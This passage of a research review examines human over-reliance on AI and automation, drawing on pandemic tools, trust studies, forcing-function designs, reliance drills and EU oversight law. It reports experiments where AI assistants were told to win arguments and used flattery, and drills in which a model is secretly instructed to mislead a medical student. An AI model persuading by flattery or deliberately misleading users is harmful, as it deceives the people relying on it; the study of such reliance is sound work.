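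These participants lost at most a little money, and none lost a university place, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a school or hospital would withdraw an AI system after a public outcry.

### Skills that fade unnoticed

The pandemic evidence for this pattern is weaker than it appears. The pilot who forgot to lower the wheels discovered he was rusty at a bad moment, but airlines expected returning pilots to be rusty, and the trainee at Medan knew he was inexperienced.

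People who work with AI every day have no time away from work to make them suspect they have lost skill, so the prediction may hold better for AI than it did for pilots. Researchers found the Polish colonoscopy doctors' lower detection rate only by counting results from days that a trial had scheduled without AI. They did not ask whether the doctors had noticed a change. However, the Othello players who had used a coach overrated how well they later played unaided.

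Neither study tested the prediction directly. Researchers could test it by asking people to estimate their unaided score before taking the AI away, then comparing the estimate with their actual score.

### Trust and politics

During the pandemic, governments gave the advice, so people's opinions of politicians affected whether people followed it. Private companies make most AI systems, and it is less obvious which party's supporters would be more likely to trust them.

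In *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Democrats and Republicans supported autonomous vehicles about equally in 2018, but by 2020 strong Democrats were 7 per cent more likely than strong Republicans to support them. Republicans supported autonomous weapons more than Democrats did in both years, and party made no significant difference to support for autonomous surgery. People therefore seem to have judged each technology by its purpose rather than by a partisan view of automation in general.

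These opinions are about whether society should adopt a technology, so they do not show whether a Republican would follow a chatbot's advice more readily than a Democrat would. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research that found that shared values fostered trust between people and that similarity to an adviser affected whether people took advice. If the same is true of chatbots, voters might come to prefer one that shares their politics and then check it less, though it is too early to say that they do.

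### Cases known because they failed

One objection is that the best-known pandemic cases are well known because something went wrong. Suppose public bodies trust their preferred instrument on 1,000 occasions when other evidence contradicts it, and the instrument is right on 950 of them. Journalists and inquiries investigate the other 50, in which officials over-relied on the instrument. Anyone who reads the inquiries will conclude that officials defer too much, even though deferring was the right decision 95 per cent of the time.

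The objection applies most to the patterns drawn from Immensa, the exam model and Stanford, which all made the news because they failed. It applies less to the findings on isolation and politics, because those surveys and phone records covered people whether or not anything had gone wrong. One airline's flight recorders also captured every flight, including uneventful ones.

Newsworthy failures are also not representative of the errors people make. No inquiry describes an app user who ignored a correct alert and infected a stranger on a bus. Famous cases therefore probably make over-reliance look more common, relative to under-reliance, than it was.

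AI experiments have a similar problem. Researchers plant errors to see how people respond, and Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard and would argue about. The pandemic cases and the AI experiments agree partly because investigators in both fields went looking for wrong advice. The failures still help explain how people come to defer. At Test and Trace, for example, the team that could have spotted the fault was not in the discussions. But the failures cannot show how often people defer wrongly.

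### How using a chatbot differs from living through a pandemic

Many people took COVID-19 tests because a government, employer or school told them to, and some faced a legal duty to isolate. Most people use a chatbot because they want help. Obedience probably explains some of the trust in wrong PCR results, but little of the trust someone places in a chatbot's recipe. An employee whose manager requires her to use an AI system is closer to the pandemic case.

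It is unclear whether an emergency makes people rely on machines more or less. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* summarises research in which people had more confidence in AI for low-stakes tasks, such as sorting data, than in healthcare or criminal justice. But Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, combined the results of 120 studies and found almost no correlation on average between the riskiness of a task and trust in AI (0.03). The correlation was 0.02 in online studies and 0.59 in studies done in person, although the in-person estimate is very imprecise. The gap may exist because people taking an online survey don't feel much risk. If the in-person result is right, people trust AI more when more is at stake, and evidence from the pandemic would overstate how much they trust it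 in ordinary life.

The NHS app sent alerts unprompted, while a chatbot normally answers only when asked. Under-reliance on a chatbot can therefore mean never asking it, as it often did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can also rephrase the question until she gets one she prefers, but users of the app had no way to change an alert.

A lateral flow test gives a result but does not try to persuade the user to accept it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, studies of reliance on AI became much more common around 2020, but they typically examined systems that gave a single label, which is closer to a test result than to a conversation. Jones and colleagues found that conversations with an AI assistant were substantially more persuasive than a static message stating the assistant's answer. Flattery was the tactic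 most closely associated with successful persuasion. Correct answers were only slightly more persuasive than incorrect ones, and only when participants had been confident in their own answer.

Evidence from tests and alerts may therefore understate how much a chatbot can mislead people. However, the researchers had told their AI assistants to win the argument, and a company would not normally give that instruction to a chatbot that helps with tax returns.

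People also used the pandemic tools for only a short time. *52 Weeks Later* (2023) surveyed people in three rounds and found that their willingness to use COVID-19 apps fell slightly for most purposes, with no sign that they grew more attached to the apps as they got used to them. But a COVID-19 app that works well may do nothing visible for months, while a chatbot can give someone a useful answer every day. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, such successes make people stop checking. The pandemic offers no evidence about how ten years of such successes would affect people.

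### Is reliance a trait?

The analogy would be much stronger if some people over-relied on every kind of aid. Someone who believed a wrong test result would then be likely to believe a chatbot's wrong answer, even in a very different setting. Psychologists study a tendency of this kind, called the propensity to trust automation. *More Than a Feeling* quotes a definition of it as a person's overall tendency to trust automation, "independent of context or a specific system".

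The tendency to trust automated technology seems real. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) developed a questionnaire to measure it, partly from a study of 669 people, and reports that scores were consistent when people took it again. Technology-related outcomes were more closely linked to these scores than to a measure of trust in other people.

Propensity to trust also affects first impressions. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people estimated an AI's accuracy from 0 to 100 before getting any feedback on its performance. Each extra point on a five-point scale of propensity to trust was associated with an estimate 8.4 points higher.

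But many other things affect trust. The next table gives some of the average correlations that Yu found.

| Factor | Correlation with trust in AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the AI is capable | 0.70 | 0.61 to 0.79 |
| Favourable attitude to technology | 0.65 | 0.37 to 0.93 |
| Social influence | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Seeing the AI as human-like | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.42 |
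| Transparency | 0.26 | 0.21 to 0.31 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| The AI's performance | 0.24 | 0.18 to 0.30 |
| Experience with AI | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.31 |

Age, gender and education had no significant relationship with trust. Trust was much more closely related to people's opinion of the AI's ability than to its performance. Part of that difference may arise because trust and opinion of ability are nearly the same thing and are often measured in the same questionnaire. But *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier meta-analysis of 65 articles, also found that some factors that predict trust are unrelated to how well the AI performs. Across 90 studies, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate correlation between trust and how well an AI can explain itself, which is consistent with Yu's figure for transparency.

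A correlation of 0.25 is a weak basis for predicting what any one person will do. Of every 100 people with an above-average propensity to trust, about 58 would have above-average trust in a particular AI, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. Yu also found that the estimate for propensity depended on how she filled in missing data.

The link to behaviour is probably weaker still. Yu found a correlation of 0.26 between a trusting attitude and trusting behaviour. If propensity affects behaviour only by changing people's attitudes, its correlation with behaviour would be

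$$0.25 \times 0.26 \approx 0.07$$

The 58 people in every 100 would then fall to 52.

Studies disagree about whether people who are more inclined to trust technology also rely on it more. *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, an experiment with 250 people, found that this propensity predicted trust and that trust affected reliance. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) cites research in which people with a higher propensity relied more on correct AI advice, but *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites other studies in which propensity did not predict reliance. A true correlation of 0.07 would help explain the disagreement, because an experiment with 250 people would detect a correlation that small only about one time in five.

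Trust in a particular system predicts reliance somewhat better, but it doesn't help people tell good advice from bad. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, trust explained 5.8 per cent of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards an AI's advice. Those who trusted the AI more accepted more of its corrections but also abandoned more of their own correct answers.

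Reliance may not be a single tendency. Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, asked people to decide 24 times for each of four funds whether to invest. Humans ran two of the funds and algorithms ran the other two, with nearly identical returns. Some people avoided the algorithms because they expected lower returns from them. Others expected equal returns but wanted a higher return before they would trust an algorithm. A person's score on one of these tendencies did not predict their score on the other.

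People whose first fund was run by an algorithm also trusted algorithms more afterwards. The chance order of a person's experiences can therefore produce what looks like a fixed trait. If something similar happens outside the laboratory, a person's first experience with a chatbot might affect how much she later relies on it more than anything she did in 2020.

The correlations are weak on average but could be stronger among a few people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions about national security, found that people did not switch to an AI's answer steadily more often as their general trust in AI rose. Those with the least trust were the most likely to resist the AI's advice. Someone who refused every pandemic app on principle may well refuse chatbots too, even if moderate trust in one does little to predict moderate trust in the other.

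### Public trust before and after the pandemic

Unusually, Horowitz and colleagues surveyed people both before and after the pandemic began, and support for most autonomous systems fell between the surveys. It fell even though the pandemic had given people a new reason to prefer machines, which can't catch or spread a virus.

| Somewhat or very supportive | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 48% | 50% |
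| Autonomous surgery | 45% | 38% |
| Autonomous cyber defence | 58% | 47% |
| Autonomous weapons | 41% | 31% |

The small rise for vehicles could be due to chance. In 2020, people who knew someone who had died of COVID-19 were more supportive of autonomous surgery than other people, averaging 2.51 on a scale from 1 to 4 compared with 2.35. But the average for everyone in 2018 was 2.48, so their support was about the same as the overall average before the pandemic.

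Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They had asked some of the same questions in 17 of those countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, people had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it as they used it more. In the later survey, 66 per cent used AI regularly and 46 per cent were willing to trust it.

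On those figures, at least 20 per cent of people used AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Some of them may still have trusted the AI they used, because the researchers asked each person about only one of four kinds, including AI for hiring and AI for healthcare. For example, a student who uses a chatbot every day might not trust software to choose between job applicants.

Even so, AI use has grown while trust in it has fallen, and this is hard to reconcile with a simple analogy to the NHS app. Many people refused to install the app because they distrusted it. The difference may be that a chatbot helps its user, while the app mainly protected other people and might tell its user to stay at home.

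Both pairs of surveys had different respondents each time, so neither can show whether individuals changed their minds. The two pairs also covered different technologies, so they cannot be joined into one series running from 2018 to 2025. It is therefore unknown whether the pandemic had any lasting effect on trust in AI.

### The study nobody has done

Nobody appears to have measured the same people's reliance on pandemic tools and later on AI. Such a study would need records made at the time, because few people can accurately recall what they did after a test in 2021. For example, researchers might use testing records to find out who took another test after a negative result from the Immensa laboratory, which would suggest that they doubted it. They could then give the people in those records a set of problems and an AI that is right on some and wrong on others, and check whether those who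 had accepted a wrong test result also followed more of the AI's wrong answers.

The study would need about 1,600 people to complete both parts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.07. In a Swiss study of contact tracing, *Predicting the use of a COVID-19 contact tracing application* (2023), only 270 of 1,525 participants completed both surveys. At that rate, researchers would have to start with about 9,000 people. Those who stayed might also be unusually cooperative, and so more willing than most people to act on a test result or a chatbot's advice.

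A correlation could reflect trust in authority rather than a general tendency to trust machines. Someone who accepted a PCR result because the government endorsed it might accept an AI's answer because the experimenter seemed to endorse it. Researchers would therefore need to measure trust in authority separately, along with income, education and knowledge of each task.

Researchers could start a cheaper study now by giving the same people an imaginary home test, a phone alert and a chatbot, planting errors in all three, and repeating the exercise a year later. This would show whether a person who follows one faulty aid tends to follow the others, though not how people behave in an emergency.

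## What reduces over-reliance and preserves skill?

In one experiment, making people pause before they took an AI's advice cut over-reliance from 64 to 48 per cent. It did not make their answers more accurate overall, apparently because they also resisted some good advice. There is less evidence on how to preserve skill. Medical experts, for example, recommend regular practice without AI but have no results showing that it works.

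### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's answer first may never work out their own. Designers therefore use "cognitive forcing functions", features that interrupt people before they can accept advice. One such feature hides the AI's advice until the person has answered, so that they can compare the two answers.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), the classic test, predates today's chatbots and used a simulated AI. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. The AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In some rounds, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

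| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people did much better with the forcing designs than with an immediate suggestion, but still far worse than people with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs made almost no difference to how well people did. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 72 per cent without them.

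The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting 30 seconds. People also found these designs more complicated, and staff may try to bypass a feature that annoys them.

Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed particularly among participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

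Ashktorab and colleagues tested forcing designs with 34 people using a language model to write answers to employees' questions. The designs improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from false facts in the model's output. Some people added the model's text to their own correct answers even when the two conflicted, which is possible in a text box but not in a multiple-choice question that requires a single answer.

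People who supervise AI agents often have to judge a plan instead of an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, some containing errors. Participants first had to consider what the plan assumed, what would happen if a step changed, both, or neither. Those who considered the assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than those who considered a changed step.

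However, neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. Adjusting for differences between participants also reversed the prompts' ranking on accuracy, which is another reason for caution. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it produced the worse results, so a company should not choose a design by asking users which they prefer.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

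*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises older research by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not improve the combined performance of people and AI.

In five later studies with 731 people, described in *AI Watchdog*, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, a person can check a route drawn through a maze much faster than she can find one. But a radiologist who reads a paragraph on why a shadow looks like a tumour may still have to examine the whole scan.

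The same principle could apply to chatbots. Kim and colleagues noticed that people read a language model's answer more carefully after spotting a contradiction in it, and suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. A link to a source may also help if the reader can find the relevant sentence quickly. But explanations and sources may make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to research cited in *Is That Clear?*.

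### Showing uncertainty

Adding "I'm not sure, but..." to a chatbot's answers can make people rely on them less. This improves people's decisions only if they become more sceptical of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people and advice written by GPT-4o. Participants answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice, which was right half the time on the LSAT questions. One group saw the advice unaltered, a second saw it with a disclaimer, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw an argument for an answer but not the answer itself.

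| LSAT questions | Relied on themselves when the advice was bad | Followed the advice when it was good |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 66% |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 52% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 63% | 58% |

Everyone in this trial decided on an answer before seeing the AI's advice, yet people given plain advice still usually followed it when it was bad. The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. None of the changes significantly improved accuracy. After seeing the advice, participants got 46 per cent of the LSAT questions right. They could have got 62 per cent right if they had followed the AI only when it was right.

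Highlighting made people 18 percentage points more likely to resist bad advice and 14 points less likely to follow good advice, though the second difference could be due to chance. If both figures are accurate, highlighting helps only when the AI is wrong in more than about 44 per cent of its disagreements with the person, leaving out those where both are wrong. A good AI would be wrong much less often than that. The red words were also a poor guide to errors, because they marked places where the model gave no single word a high probability. That can happen when two words, such as "large" and "big", would be equally accurate.

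*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) treats this trial as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That seems too pessimistic about the LSAT results, where the disclaimer did change behaviour. But participants typically finished in about ten minutes, and someone who sees the same disclaimer every day may stop reading it.

### Making people answer for accuracy

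In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to their cockpit experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants showed less automation bias when told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This is an old laboratory result, but it fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected more of a chatbot's wrong answers when they were paid for accuracy and got immediate feedback.

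Accountability can also make over-reliance worse, depending on what people have to justify. The radiologists in Bernstein's study may have ordered some unneeded scans because they feared having to explain a disagreement with the AI. A hospital that investigates only the doctors who wrongly overruled an AI will teach its staff to agree with the AI. To reward accuracy, the hospital also has to review cases where doctors wrongly followed the AI, which takes time and requires knowing the right answer.

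### Keeping pilots in practice

In Europe and the United States, airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, which they can do in an approved simulator. This rule ensures that a pilot has taken off and landed recently, but not that she did so well or without automation. If she disconnects the autopilot at 1,000 feet, she may fly by hand for only a minute or two before touching down, so her three landings could include less than five minutes of hand-flying.

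In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable. Hand-flying adds to the crew's workload, so it makes more sense on a quiet approach in good weather than in a storm.

The evidence for these measures is indirect. Ebbatson found that pilots who had flown more recently had better manual control, but he did not randomly assign them to fly more. The airline whose safety breaches fell during the pandemic had introduced extra training, but there was no comparison group. It is plausible that practice rules preserve skill, but these studies can't show how much practice is enough.

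### Working without AI in medicine

The European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic "AI-off" practice to preserve independent judgement. Its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), gives no results from hospitals that have tried this.

Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, recommend regular tests of what surgeons can do without AI. They also want simulations in which the AI gives wrong advice, the data are corrupt or a device fails. These measures are precautions, since Velicki and colleagues accept that nobody has yet established that AI erodes manual skill in heart surgery.

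In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection declined even though they worked without AI on some days. If AI caused the decline, such days may not be enough to preserve skill. Doctors might need longer breaks from AI, or feedback on what they miss, but no study described here compares these options.

Days without AI can also harm patients. Judging by the pooled colonoscopy trials, doctors working without AI would find an adenoma in about 8 fewer of every 100 patients than they would with it. Practising on simulations avoids this risk, though success in a simulator may not carry over to real patients.

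Clinics can also use unaided work to measure skill, but this takes a long time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland, a clinic would need about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after it. A doctor who does five on one AI-free day a week would take more than three years to complete the second set. To get results sooner, clinics would have to pool their doctors' examinations, which could hide a serious decline in one doctor.

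The evidence is better for tutors that withhold answers. In Bastani's randomised trial, the guided maths tutor largely avoided the loss of learning that the unrestricted chatbot caused. Withholding information is less useful when someone has to judge a finished answer. *AI Watchdog* cites research in which partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. A trainee may therefore learn more from a hint, while a specialist who has a patient waiting may need to check the full working.

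### Planting errors to test staff

An employer could add mistakes to an AI's output to find out whether staff are checking it. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their employees.

In one of their example drills, a language model receives hidden instructions to mislead a medical student. A patient has a heart sound that suggests an atrial septal defect, a hole between the heart's upper chambers, but the model says it indicates a narrowed valve. A student who reports the mistake passes the drill. A student who accepts it may be over-relying on the model, but only if she would have got the answer right alone. Otherwise, she needs to learn more about heart sounds.

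The organisers first decide what kind of error to plant and how much harm it could do. After the drill, they correct any mistakes that got through and explain the exercise to staff. They might then warn or train someone who missed an error, or redesign the work if many people missed it. Hunter and colleagues argue that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for drills on live systems.

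Drills could also make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. Drills should therefore include correct advice too, and the scoring should count how often staff wrongly reject it. Otherwise, staff could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

A single planted error says little about one person, since someone who catches 80 per cent of errors will still fail one drill in five, and someone who catches only half will pass half the time. An employer can learn more by combining results across a department, which may also make staff less anxious. Hunter and colleagues propose these drills but do not test whether they reduce over-reliance. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command shows that a drill can reveal a problem, but does not show that it can fix one.

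### Getting warnings to someone who can act

Staff who notice an error also need a way to report it. UK government investigators found that three separate systems handled incidents during the Immensa failure, covering testing supplies, local authorities and public health. When the testing team wanted more information in mid-September, it asked the helpline network but not the regional teams that worked with councils. The investigators could not identify any clinician responsible for quality from swab to result.

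One recommendation was a single system for reporting and managing incidents. Investigators should also collect all concerns in one place, including those from the public, test each possible cause against the evidence, and invite outside challenge. These recommendations don't mention a power to stop a suspect system, although that power mattered in practice. Officials suspended the laboratory on 12 October, the day they set up an incident management team.

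Stopping a system by mistake can do harm. Immensa's laboratory was processing about 10,000 tests a day, so stopping it over a false alarm could have delayed thousands of results. An organisation can reduce this risk by letting the person who receives complaints order a quick independent check, such as sending some samples to another laboratory, before deciding whether to stop the system.

Staff also need enough time to notice errors. If an AI drafts 60 replies to patients and a doctor has half an hour to approve them, she has 30 seconds to read each one, check the patient's record and correct the draft. Her employer may have bought the software to save the time that careful checking would take.

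Experiments support the general point. Shaw and Nave's participants did worse under time pressure, and people in the 1993 cockpit study monitored well when they had no other task. Neither study tested staffing in a real workplace, so they don't show how much time a hospital or office should allow.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output produced". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,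 training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that amendments in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Before the amendments, Kourounis and colleagues expected the Act to apply to medical AI by August 2027.

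Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that overseers are aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to prevent it. Doctors in the Pakistani trial had been trained to use language models critically, yet those given faulty advice still did worse than those given good advice. Regulators could ask for stronger evidence, such as the share of planted errors that overseers catch in a realistic test.

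Critics also object that requiring a human overseer may do little more than give the company someone to blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Hunter and colleagues, its software did not account for people crossing outside a designated crossing, and police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had watched the road. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company. The driver had a duty to watch, but the company had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned people do badly.

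The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Velicki and colleagues similarly argue that a doctor who has to click "accept" without the time, information or authority to challenge an AI is not exercising meaningful oversight. The objection is a good reason to judge oversight by whether the overseer could realistically have prevented the error, instead of by whether the company had appointed an overseer.

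### When checking makes results worse

If an AI is much better than the person checking it, more checking can lower accuracy. Suppose the person in the email example still judges 70 of 100 emails correctly on her own, but a new aid judges 95 correctly. If she overrules the aid whenever they disagree, she might correct 3 of its 5 errors but misjudge 28 emails that it got right.

If she follows the aid every time, she scores 95. If $c$ is the share of its 3 errors that she corrects, and $w$ is the share of the 28 good answers that she wrongly overrules, checking improves her score only if

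$$3c > 28w$$

Even if she corrects all 3 errors, she loses the benefit if she wrongly overrules the aid more than twice. With the older aid, which was right on 80 emails, she could have corrected up to 12 errors. A forcing design that improved her results with the older aid could easily worsen them with the current one.

In the GPT-4 trial, the model alone easily outscored doctors, while doctors with access to it did barely better than those without. This suggests that the concern is realistic, at least for written cases. Access did not save much time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with GPT-4 spent 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

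The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If an error on any of the 3 emails that only she judges correctly would cost her employer £100,000, and each wrong overruling wastes five minutes, she should check carefully even if her score falls. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends adding friction at critical decision points, which makes more sense than interrupting people equally often at every decision. But someone has to identify the critical decisions in advance.

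Human checks can also reveal that a normally reliable kind of system has failed, as at Immensa. An organisation can guard against such failures without asking everyone to question every result. For example, officials could have sent Immensa ten samples typical of infected people without identifying them. A working laboratory would have reported nine or ten as positive, whereas Immensa's would probably have reported about two.

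### Which skills are worth keeping

People have given up many skills without much harm. Few accountants need to do long division by hand, because they can pick up another calculator if one breaks and can catch most large errors with a rough estimate. Practising long division every week would take time they could spend learning something more useful.

Whether to preserve a skill depends partly on how soon someone would need it if the automated aid failed, and partly on whether people need it to notice the aid's errors.

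| Skill | What happens if the aid fails | Is practice worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Long division by hand | People use another calculator | Rarely |
| Finding the way without satnav | Most drivers arrive late, but an ambulance may arrive too late | For ambulance crews, but not for most drivers |
| Landing an airliner by hand | The pilots may have minutes or less to take over | Yes |
| Finding adenomas without AI | A clinic can postpone some examinations, but may not notice growths the software misses | Yes, while doctors can find growths that it misses |

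How hard the skill would be to regain also matters. Training a heart surgeon takes far longer than relearning how to format a table, which an office worker can do in an afternoon. Velicki and colleagues argue that a heart surgery department should be able to keep patients safe when its technology is down.

To preserve its skills, an organisation doesn't need every employee to keep all of them. It could keep a small group in regular practice, provided that someone from the group is always available when needed. The group would also have to train its successors, or the skill would disappear when its members retired. This arrangement would not work for pilots, who cannot wait for an expert to arrive.

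If Bainbridge is right that people understand a process by working on it, those who stop doing a task may also lose the ability to check it. An employer can test this before letting everyone stop, by randomly choosing some staff to continue practising while others stop, then planting the same errors for both groups a year later. If those who stopped catch just as many errors and can still cope when the aid fails, the practice was probably unnecessary.
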